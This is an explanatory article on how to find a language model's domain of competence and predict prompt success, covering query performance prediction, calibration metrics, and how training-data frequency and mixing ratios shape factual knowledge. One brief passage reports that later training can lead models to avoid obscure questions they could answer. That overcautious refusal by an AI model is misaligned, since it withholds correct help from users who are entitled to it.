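# Finding a language model's domain of competence and predicting whether a prompt falls within it

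## What a domain of competence is and what it means to predict a prompt's success

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and then replies in text to a request, called a prompt. The same model may solve a textbook calculus exercise nearly every time and misdate a minor treaty more often than not. A model's domain of competence is the set of prompts on which its success rate, when it is run in a given way, meets a chosen threshold. Prompt performance prediction means estimating, before the model writes any answer, how likely it is to succeed on a given prompt.

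The wording of an answer is a poor guide to either. A generative system always expresses its answers with "apparent confidence", as Allan, Choi and colleagues (2024) put it in *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI*, and its tone stays much the same whether the content is right or wrong. People generally overestimate the accuracy of what LLMs write, according to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of a study by its cognitive and computer scientists.

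### A gap that a workshop named in 2024

Allan and colleagues report on a meeting held in Washington on 19 and 20 July 2024 with support from the Computing Community Consortium. The 44 experts there, more than half of them from information retrieval (the field behind search engines), drew up research tasks for the next five and ten years. One of the five-year tasks concerns an LLM's "domain of competency". In their view, no evaluation method could yet determine what that domain is, or how the model would perform inside or outside a given domain. Such a method would let people judge whether a model suits a purpose. It would also open a new research area, which they proposed calling Prompt Performance Prediction. This means estimating whether an LLM can deal effectively with a prompt, given the model's domain or domains of competence.

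The paper states several beliefs about where competence comes from. LLMs distil knowledge from their training text, but it is unclear what that knowledge is or which domains it covers. General-purpose models need specialising, which explains why there are many models for single languages or fields. Bigger models should do better in more domains. But even a very big model may have too little training data in some domain, and it may get worse in a domain as other domains grow and that domain's share of the data shrinks.

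That conjecture about shares implies that a model could get worse at veterinary questions even if its training set keeps all its veterinary text. Suppose 1 billion of the set's 100 billion tokens (word fragments) are veterinary. If its makers add other text until the total reaches 1 trillion, the veterinary share drops from 1% to 0.1%. Experimenters can test the conjecture by varying the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from each domain.

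The workshop tested nothing. Its report summarizes discussions held under the Chatham House rule, so it attributes no idea to a named person, and it doesn't cite sources as a journal article would. Its passage on domains of competence refers to no experiment. The report is good evidence of what the specialists there thought was missing in mid-2024, but weaker evidence that it was missing, and some of it already existed. *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction* (March 2024) describes a separate, smaller language model that learns to predict an LLM's score on a task from the text of the instruction, much like what researchers now call an assessor. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, cite earlier work by Kadavath and others (2022) in which models rated the correctness of their own answers. For language models, the idea was therefore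 older than the name, which research on image generation had already been using for a year.

### The ancestor in search engines

Search engineers faced the same problem long before LLMs. A search system that does very well on average can still return poor results for particular queries, and a 2010 book by Carmel and Yom-Tov takes this variance as its starting point. Query performance prediction aims to estimate how good a query's results will be without asking people to judge their relevance. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) gives the usual division into pre-retrieval and post-retrieval methods. Pre-retrieval methods use only features of the query, such as its length or the rarity of its words. Post-retrieval methods run the search and examine the results, for instance the scores or text of the top documents.

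The classic method is the clarity score, which Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002) introduced in *Predicting Query Performance*. Their example is a user who wants articles on the soccer World Cup and types "World Cup" into a collection of 1988 news stories. In that collection most of the articles that use those words often are about chess tournaments, so the soccer articles turn up only here and there in the list. The query is ambiguous relative to the collection, and the clarity score puts a number on the ambiguity. The program takes documents that contain at least one query word and weights each by how probable the query would be if someone drew words at random from that document. It then averages the word frequencies of those documents into a distribution P(w|Q), the vocabulary that goes with the query Q. Finally it measures how far this distribution lies from the word frequencies of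 the whole collection:

clarity(Q) = Σ over all words w of P(w|Q) · log₂ [ P(w|Q) / P(w|collection) ]

A query scores high when it picks out one topic, because it gives unusual weight to a few topical words, and low when it matches many topics, because it then resembles the collection as a whole. For example, a question about changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits, while "What adjustments should be made once federal action occurs?" scored 0.37.

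Across six sets of test queries, the rank correlation between clarity and the actual quality of the results ranged from 0.37 to 0.58, where 0 means no relation between two orderings and 1 means the same order. The average rarity of the query's words, which can be measured before retrieval and takes much less computation, had correlations of 0.29 to 0.47 and was the better predictor on one newswire collection. Looking at the results therefore usually helped, though by less than one might expect. In one failure, for a topic about the finances of the telephone company MCI, software had expanded the acronym into "Multiport Communications Interface". That query scored high for clarity but retrieved nothing relevant. As Cronen-Townsend and colleagues observe, the score doesn't depend on what the user wanted, so it can't detect when a clear query is about the wrong topic.

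Two decades of further work have not made such predictors dependable. In *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025) tested the established ones on four document collections with several search methods. For the standard ranking method BM25, one well-known predictor had a correlation with result quality of 0.41 on a collection of news and government documents and −0.12 on a large web collection. In their analysis of variance, the collection accounted for about 41% of the variation in the correlations and the search method for about 2%. When they used the predictions to choose a search method for each query, the gains were marginal.

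Few of these methods apply directly to LLMs. A model that writes its answer returns no ranked list with scores to examine, and there is no document collection to consult for word statistics, as *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. This rules out the post-retrieval methods and many of the pre-retrieval ones. In April 2025, the organisers of QPP++, a workshop on query performance prediction, were still asking for papers on how to predict the quality of an LLM's text for a given prompt.

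### The same name for image generators

Bizzozzero, Bendidi and Risser-Maroix (2023) introduced the phrase "prompt performance prediction" in *Prompt Performance Prediction for Image Generation*. They chose a new term because a prompt produces new content instead of retrieving existing content as a query does, so a predictor can use only the prompt. Because one prompt yields many different images, they defined the performance of a prompt T as the average score of the J images that the generator makes from it, R(T) = (1/J) · Σ R(image j). They then fitted a linear model to predict that average from a numerical encoding of the prompt.

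With the best encoding in each case, predicted and actual scores correlated at between 0.57 and 0.83, depending on the generator and on what the score measured (looks, memorability or composition). Six automatic graders, not people, scored the images in this test, so the correlations show how predictable the graders are. In *PQPP*, Poesina, Costache and colleagues (2024) had 147 annotators judge images from two generators for 10,200 prompts. They also used the same texts as queries for image search and found that a prompt's difficulty in one task was only weakly related to its difficulty in the other, so difficulty depends on the system that handles the prompt. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) likewise predicts a prompt's mean score over images that start from different random noise.

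### Success rate and domain of competence

For language models the corresponding average is the success rate. An LLM usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer at one attempt and a wrong one at the next. Write q for the prompt and π for the policy, meaning the model together with everything that fixes how it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues define

s(π, q) = the probability that an answer to q, sampled from π, is correct

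and estimate it by drawing K answers and counting the share that is right. The estimate is rough when K is small. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses five samples per prompt, which allows only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.7 will still get five right answers out of five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and look flawless. With fifty samples that practically never happens, but fifty samples cost ten times as much. This expense is much of the reason for wanting a predictor.

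The domain of competence at a threshold τ is then the set of prompts that reach it:

D(π, τ) = all prompts q with s(π, q) ≥ τ

The right threshold τ depends on how much error the user can tolerate, so someone checking drug doses should set it higher than someone brainstorming titles. The same model has a smaller domain at τ = 0.99 than at τ = 0.6.

Because π appears in the definition, the domain belongs to the model together with its settings and tools. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on three sets of mathematics problems, each time taking the most frequent of five answers. Turning its reasoning setting from low to high raised the average share of problems solved from 86.6% to 92.0% without changing its weights. Voting alone can also move the boundary. If single answers to a prompt are right 80% of the time, the prompt lies outside the domain at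 τ = 0.9, but sampling five independent answers and keeping the most common one raises the success rate to at least 94%, which brings the prompt inside. Supplying information has a similar effect. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures success for a question together with the evidence given to the model, and the same evidence can be enough for one model and too little for another. The success rate on a mathematics problem can also vary with the language it is written in. A claim that a model is competent in chemistry is therefore incomplete without details such as the language of the question and whether the model had a calculator.

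The definition also needs a way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This is easy for a sum or a quiz question, but for an image or an essay somebody has to set a standard, and people apply standards unevenly. In a study by Poesina and colleagues, annotators choosing among four grades agreed only moderately (0.54 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.75 when the researchers merged the grades into acceptable and unacceptable. A success rate also doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Blind guessing among four options, for example, is right a quarter of the time.

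A related idea is the knowledge boundary, which classifies facts rather than prompts. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) calls a fact prompt-agnostic if the model gives the right answer a probability above a threshold for every phrasing of the question, unanswerable if the probability stays below the threshold for every phrasing, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), uses a similar scheme and also distinguishes knowledge that one model lacks from knowledge that no human has. Prompt-sensitive facts make it difficult to map a domain of competence by topic, because one wording of a question can lie inside the domain and a paraphrase outside it.

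Under this definition, subjects are too coarse a unit for describing competence, though people tend to use them. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions in a subject correctly, succeeding 98% of the time on half of the prompts and 62% on the other half. At τ = 0.9, only the first half lies inside the domain. A user who goes by the average and avoids the subject gives up answers that are almost always right. If the user instead lowers the threshold to 75%, they accept the whole subject, including the half where nearly two in five answers are wrong.

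Subject and difficulty are thus separate, and difficulty has to mean difficulty for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared how hard school competition problems were for students, rated from the students' results, with how hard they were for GPT-OSS-20B. A predictor estimated the difficulty for the model from its internal activations. The two orderings correlated at about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting and about 0.45 at the high setting. As the model got better at problems that students find hard, the students' results became less useful for predicting where it would fail.

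### Before the answer and after it

A predictor is a function that takes a prompt and returns an estimate of s(π, q), usually a number between 0 and 1, without letting the model answer. *VAP3* (2025) adapts an old distinction from search to LLMs, separating pre-generation prediction from post-generation prediction. A post-generation method can check the answer's arithmetic or compare several samples, so it should be more accurate. But it runs only after the model has used the compute to answer, which can be considerable for a long chain of reasoning. With an estimate beforehand, the system can reword the prompt, pass it to another model (routing), or ask the user to clarify the question, all before the user sees a bad answer.

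Predicting success is harder to distinguish from checking an answer when a model reasons at length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts correctness 48 tokens into the reasoning, using only cases in which the model has not yet stated an answer. By then the model has already done some of the computation, but there is no answer to check. A reasoning model asked to forecast its own success may also solve the entire task in hidden reasoning before it gives the number. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) switched reasoning off when it collected forecasts for single-step coding tasks, and every model still overestimated its success.

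### Judging a predictor

Discrimination and calibration both matter in a predictor, and it can have either without the other. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) makes the same distinction when comparing models with their users. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well models and users tell right answers from wrong ones, and the calibration gap is the difference between a model's confidence and that of the people who read its answers.

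The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose a model succeeds on prompts that the predictor scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and fails on prompts it scored 0.6 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The predictor in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reached 0.758. A second language model that read only the visible text of the reasoning reached 0.770, which was too close for the test to distinguish the two predictors.

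Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. If a predictor rates a hundred prompts at 80%, about eighty of them should succeed. Halving every score in the small example above would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order stays the same. In the subject with 80% average accuracy, a predictor that rates every prompt at 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't distinguish the reliable half from the rest. Accepting prompts above a threshold such as τ = 0.9 requires both a ranking that separates good prompts from bad and calibrated scores, so that the threshold corresponds to the intended success rate.

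In that same subject, even an ideal predictor, one that knows every success rate exactly, would have an AUROC below 1. If the model tries 1,000 prompts, 500 from each half, it succeeds on 490 from the reliable half and 310 from the other, and fails on 10 and 190. The ideal predictor assigns 0.98 to each prompt in the reliable half and 0.62 to each prompt in the other. A random success comes from the reliable half 61% of the time, and a random failure only 5% of the time. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.78. It falls short of 1 because of randomness in the model's sampling, which no predictor could remove by reading the prompt. The highest achievable AUROC therefore differs between models and benchmarks, which makes their AUROC figures hard to compare.

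Every such figure also depends on where the test prompts come from. Researchers commonly train a predictor on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, because the test prompts resemble the training prompts. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts unlike the training prompts, such as those from a new benchmark or subject, and is closer to the conditions a system faces in deployment. For example, a predictor trained on school exercises, where the model succeeds 80% of the time, may still give scores near 0.8 on olympiad problems, where the model succeeds 30% of the time. Those scores would be poorly calibrated, though they might still rank the problems correctly by how likely the model is to succeed.

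In practice the ordering often gets worse too. The image benchmark *PQPP* includes a text-only predictor for GLIDE, one of its two generators. On test prompts from the same benchmark, its predictions correlated with human judgments at 0.566. When the researchers trained it on photo captions alone and tested it on DrawBench, a set of prompts that other researchers wrote to challenge image generators, the correlation fell to 0.237. The correlation for a predictor that also used the generated images fell from 0.649 to 0.417. Using the images therefore raised the correlation by 0.083 on the benchmark's own prompts and by 0.180 on DrawBench.

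## How training data decides which domains a model knows

A language model learns most of its facts during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Whether it can later answer a question about a fact depends on how often the text states that fact and what share of the text comes from the fact's domain. These two quantities tend to be correlated within one collection, so separating their effects requires special experiments. Those experiments also test two conjectures that Allan and colleagues recorded at the 2024 workshop. The first is that bigger models do well in more domains, and the second is that a model does worse in a domain when other domains outgrow it.

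### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often a fact appears in training text by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its object. Earlier work had found that such documents often state the fact. The team ran an entity linker, a program that matches names to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text and recorded which people, places and things each document mentions. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then ran the linker on quiz questions with known answers. For the question of which city Dante was born in, the relevant document count is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence. If a question names several things, they use the one that shares the most documents with the answer.

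The count is noisy. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it, so the precision is about 60%.

Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models followed the same trend, as did the GPT-Neo family, which was trained on a different collection of documents. The subject and answer have to appear in the same documents. Among questions where they shared fewer than five, the number of documents mentioning either one alone did not predict accuracy.

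Models do worse on questions with few relevant documents in the training text, and this is not because those questions are harder to understand. Human annotators, who had the Wikipedia text in front of them, did best on these questions. Because the annotators could read the text, their results don't show that people remember rare facts better. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo models the right paragraph, the models' accuracy followed the human trend.

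Kandpal and colleagues got more direct evidence by retraining a model. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web collection called C4. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first model had done badly on those too. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for fewer steps and was slightly weaker overall. This explains some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

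### Better counts

A more accurate way of counting entity mentions gives much the same result. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labels the entities that each passage of English Wikipedia mentions, including indirect mentions. In an article about an American football player, "Buffalo" can mean his team or the city where it plays, and "the team" can mean the Buffalo Bills. A plain text search for "Buffalo" confuses the team with the city and misses the indirect mention. As more passages were retrieved per entity, the precision of text search fell to as low as 27%, while the precision of the labels stayed above 97%.

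They then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on the labelled text. On PopQA, a set of questions about things of varying popularity, these models reached 7.4% accuracy overall but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often occur together in that text. Copies saved during training showed that the models both learned and forgot frequent facts more than rare ones, so how often a fact appears in the text doesn't determine whether the finished model retains it.

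Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. Accuracy was 26% to 33% on facts that they matched in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and 79% to 89% on the rest. Larger models did better on the rare facts but not consistently on the frequent ones. Gottesman and colleagues found instead that size helped with facts whose entities occur together often. This may be because the tests differed. Christoph and colleagues' models only had to rank a list of candidate answers, and even the smaller ones did this well for frequent facts. Gottesman and colleagues' models had to produce the answer unaided, which is harder, and rare facts may have been too hard for all of them. If so, extra parameters would have helped most on both tests with facts that were slightly too hard for the smaller models.

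Whether a model answers correctly also depends on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly said that David Guetta is a DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a pilot test with this model, 23.7% of pairs of questions about the same fact under two names got one right answer and one wrong. Accuracy rose with both the frequency of the name in the question and the total frequency of the person or thing under all its names. A document count that pools the names will therefore overestimate a model's chance of correctly answering a question that uses an uncommon one.

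### Do recent large models still depend on frequency?

BLOOM is old and the other models above are mostly small, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper separates storing a fact from being able to recall it. A model counts as encoding a fact if, given the passage that leads up to the fact, it completes the passage correctly or answers a question about the fact in most of eight attempts. It counts as knowing the fact if it usually answers all four ordinary questions about it, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object.

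The largest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them, though, and popularity had a strong effect on which ones. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. For Gemini-3-Pro the results were:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
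| Encoded facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |

Letting the model reason before it answered raised recall by 20.1 points for the unpopular facts and 11.3 for the popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them to about 12.5 points.

Wikipedia covers fairly prominent things, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other text. Even very large models still seem to lack more obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. To answer some of the hardest, a model must name the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, along with one real paper, system, employer or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not do this reliably. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91).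 Among models of a given size, accuracy rose with release date by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had improved as quickly as small models' reasoning.

Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which makes the link with model size look tighter than it is. The flat trend over time is harder to explain by this filter, and it suggests that better training methods have not replaced parameters as a way to store rare facts.

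### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a mathematical link between rarity and error. Their theory concerns arbitrary facts, which no one can work out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a model has read n documents, each with at most one such fact. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. A statistical result dating back to Good (1953) shows that this rate approximates the probability that the next document will contain a fact the model has never seen. If 200,000 of a million documents each contain a fact found in no other, about a fifth of future documents will contain a new one.

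Now suppose the model writes text whose statements are as common as they are in real documents. It must then spend about a fifth of its output on statements that were not in its training text. It can't tell which of those are true, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that fifth will be false. With probability of at least 99% over the choice of training set,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

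Calibration here describes the text a model generates, not a predictor's scores. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, those statements have that same frequency, on average, in real text. With a million documents, a monofact rate of 0.20 and a billion falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms add up to about 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 19% of the statements it generates. With a miscalibration of 0.15, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 4%.

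The result depends on strong assumptions. The training documents are independent, error-free samples from an unchanging world, the model writes without a prompt, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in text. Without the assumption that unseen statements are equally common, the bound gains an error term that grows with the number of documents. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound then no longer constrains the error rate once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests the relation in experiments. These did not turn the inequality into a formula for predicting error rates, because the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets, so the paper reports only the qualitative relationship.

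The bound holds separately for each type of fact, so it distinguishes between domains. The minutes of local meetings may contain many details that appear nowhere else, so a calibrated model should invent a lot when it writes such minutes. Published articles appear in indexes, on CVs and on university pages, so the theory does not predict that a model will invent their titles. It also does not predict errors in arithmetic, where a rule determines what is true. Training after pre-training can reduce hallucinations while making the model less calibrated.

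The theory therefore can't explain why BLOOM-176B failed on three-quarters of the questions with about ten relevant documents. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as another possible cause of errors on repeated facts, and experiments on a domain's share of the training data also suggest this cause.

### A domain's share of the training text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these details up as short biographies, reworded each time, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Because the details were random and invented, a model could learn them only from the biographies. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the result, and counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence such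 as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right city.

The mixing ratio, r, is here the biographies' share of the training tokens. For a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, accuracy stayed near zero as r rose from 0.1 to 0.25, and climbed steadily only above 0.3. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero up to r = 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. The critical mixing ratio is the value of r at which recall starts to climb. Model size has a similar threshold. With r fixed, the smallest models recalled almost nothing, and above a certain size accuracy jumped to more than 60%.

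Longer training did not remove the threshold. At r = 0.2, the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens, by which time the 70-million-parameter model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the 410-million-parameter model about 200 times. Accuracy was still near zero in both. This experiment separates exposure from share, because exposure to each biography rose while its share of the text stayed the same. Kandpal and colleagues compared facts within one collection, where a fact that appears in more documents also makes up a larger share of the text.

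### Why the threshold is sharp

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold with the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. A model can store only so much information, and training adjusts it to lower its average prediction error, called the loss, over the whole mixture. In the ideal case, training therefore allocates the model's capacity to whatever lowers the loss most.

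Write M for the model's capacity in bits, and p for the chance that a random example from the biographies tests one particular fact. A bit spent on biographies lowers the total loss by r · p. Let F(M) be the lowest loss that M bits can achieve on the web text, so that −F′(M) is what one further bit gains there. In the mixture that gain counts with weight 1 − r. Biographies become worth storing when

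−F′(M) < p · r / (1 − r)

For example, suppose a domain has 1,000 equally common facts, so that p = 0.001, and using one more bit of capacity for web text would lower the loss there by 0.0002. At r = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.00011, so the bit is better used for web text. At r = 0.2, it is 0.00025, so the bit is better used for the facts. All the facts have the same value per bit, so they all become worth storing at the same point. Let M₀ be the capacity at which the two sides are equal. According to the theorem, an ideal model with capacity up to M₀ does no better than guessing on the facts, and one with at least M₀ plus the number of bits needed to store all the facts learns them perfectly.

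The loss on web text usually falls with model size as a power law, F(M) = C + A · M^(−α), where A and C are constants. Putting this into the condition gives, for small r,

critical mixing ratio ∝ 1 / (p · M^(α+1))

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single fact. The fact's frequency in the whole training text is r · p, the domain's share times the fact's frequency within the domain, and the model learns the fact only if this exceeds a value proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A domain's share therefore matters because it affects how often each fact appears. At the same share, a model can learn a domain with few facts but not one with many, because each fact in the smaller domain appears more often.

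To test the prediction, the researchers trained models on biographies of varying frequency and measured the threshold frequency for each model size. They had estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. They also examined existing models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. Larger models within a family were generally accurate on less popular facts, and the relationship roughly followed the predicted kind of line, though its slope differed between families.

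### Larger models and diluted domains

Both conjectures from the workshop follow from this account. Take again the 1 billion tokens of veterinary text, and suppose that a model's makers can afford to train it on 1 trillion tokens. If the whole corpus has 100 billion tokens, training goes through it ten times. If they enlarge the corpus to 1 trillion tokens, training goes through it once. They could also raise the training budget along with the corpus:

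| Size of corpus | Tokens in training | Domain's share | Times the model sees the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 1% | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.1% | 10 |

By the knapsack argument, the larger budget would not completely undo the harm, because each fact's frequency relative to the rest of the text is still a tenth of what it was. It would if only the number of exposures mattered. To keep the same facts above the threshold, the model's capacity would have to grow about sixfold with the predicted exponent (10^(1/1.283)), or a little over sevenfold with the measured one. Adding other text can therefore reduce how much of a domain a fixed-size model knows, while a sufficiently larger model trained on the same corpus retains that knowledge. These multiples are only illustrative, since they assume that the added text resembles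 the old web text and that training goes on long enough.

Facts in a real domain differ in frequency, so dilution would make the model lose the rarest ones first. It would probably retain the fact that chocolate is bad for dogs, and would be more likely to lose the dose of an unusual drug for ferrets.

The evidence that size helps is the stronger of the two. It includes Li's results on 93 models and a near-perfect log-linear trend between model size and accuracy, which Kandpal and colleagues found among BLOOM models on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. But the trend was shallow. They estimated that a model would need between a quadrillion and a quintillion parameters to match people or a strong specialised system on such questions, which is thousands to millions of times as many as BLOOM-176B has. Such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a model's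 domain expands slowly with size.

Learning a skill can also require a minimum amount of relevant training data. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with worked comparisons, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. When comparisons made up 0.01% of the training text or were absent, the models never learned the task. They first favoured the country they had read about more often, and later whichever name stood in a particular position in the question. When comparisons made up 0.1% or 1% of the text, the models learned to compare the actual areas.

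The researchers then examined OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text alone. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas, but the 13-billion-parameter model learned to after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. These results support the conjecture about size outside a synthetic setting. The researchers could not retrain the large models on different data mixtures, so the evidence on the amount of task data at that scale is indirect.

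### How far the dilution result carries over

Gu and colleagues found critical ratios of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in their small models. These thresholds cannot apply unchanged to OLMo 2, which clearly knows material from Wikipedia even though, by their account, Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of its pre-training tokens. Real models are much larger, and other websites repeat much of what Wikipedia contains, whereas the invented biographies appeared nowhere else.

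Real domains are also more varied. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia contains both simple facts and scientific theories, which may have different thresholds, so a mixture of them could show a gradual rise instead of a jump. They still expect the threshold to hold for individual facts and procedures. The broad result, that a model learns fewer facts from a domain when it is diluted with other data, is therefore easier to apply to large models than any particular ratio.

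A model can learn more facts from a domain when each fact appears more often, even if the domain's share of the training data stays the same. One way to increase the frequency is to discard part of the domain at random and repeat the rest more often. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on 1.28 million biographies and found accuracy near zero at every share up to 30%. Keeping half of the biographies raised accuracy to 37%, and keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but with 62.5% it was again nearly zero. Another way is to restate facts compactly. The researchers supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these lines amounted to 30% of the original dataset's tokens, and the domain's overall share was held at 10%, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A domain's token count alone is therefore a poor measure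 of how well a model will know it.

The theory also assumes that the domain and the rest of the text share no information. Text on human medicine contains much pharmacology that applies to animals, so adding it could improve a model's answers to some veterinary questions even as it dilutes the veterinary text. Text from other domains should help more with skills than with isolated facts. A model can learn to multiply from examples in any subject, but it can't work out a particular museum's founding year from text about other things. Even so, Gu and colleagues found a threshold for one shared skill, calculating the slope of a line, when they mixed mathematical text with web text. The dilution conjecture is best supported for facts that appear in only one domain.

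A model's accuracy depends less on its training data when it uses retrieval (fetching relevant text and adding it to the prompt). When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a standard search method, the models no longer did badly on questions about rare facts. Some dependence remained because the search worked slightly less well for those facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports a similar result for nanochat, a small model with a fully open training corpus. Without retrieval, nanochat's accuracy more than doubled from questions whose answers were rare in the corpus to questions whose answers were frequent. With retrieval, accuracy rose much more slowly with answer frequency, especially on one of the two question sets.

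Retrieval can help even when the model has already been trained on the retrieved text. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) retrieves documents from the model's pre-training data, and accuracy improved substantially where that data contained few relevant documents. A model with retrieval can therefore have a much wider domain than one would predict from the training counts.

### Data counts as a map of competence

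Counting the documents relevant to a question requires access to the training text, which most developers of leading models keep private. Public text is a partial substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to TriviaQA questions in five public collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts, so a fact that is rare in one collection is nearly always rare in the others. But they compared only English text. Developers also rephrase fact-rich text and train on it repeatedly, which changes a fact's frequency in ways that can't be measured from public collections.

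A count of shared documents can also mislead because two common names will often appear together by chance. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) proposes mutual information instead, which compares how often a subject and an object appear together to how often each appears overall. A further version adjusts for model size, so the same fact can score higher for a larger model. Any map of what a model knows should account for size, because it affects how often a fact must appear in the training data before the model starts to know it.

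For whole domains, document counts are a reasonable guide to where a model is likely to be weak. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) groups rare knowledge by language, culture, specialism and time. It cites a study in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. It also describes causes of failure that document counts don't capture. Tokenizers break words from less common languages into many fragments, and later training can teach a model to avoid obscure questions even when it has the answer.

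Training-data counts are much weaker predictors for single prompts. BLOOM-176B got up to 45% of its answers wrong even with about 10,000 relevant documents per question. In tests by Christoph and colleagues, the best model averaged only 89% on frequent facts. Prompts about similarly frequent facts, like prompts on the same subject, can differ in how reliably a model answers them.

The relevant document count is also impractical as a predictor because computing it requires the correct answer. A quiz has an answer key, but someone who asks where a little-known poet was born can't count the documents that mention both the poet and the right city. A system could count mentions of the poet alone, but Kandpal and colleagues found that such counts had no relation to accuracy among the rarest facts, where a warning would be most useful.

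## Mapping competence by testing each domain

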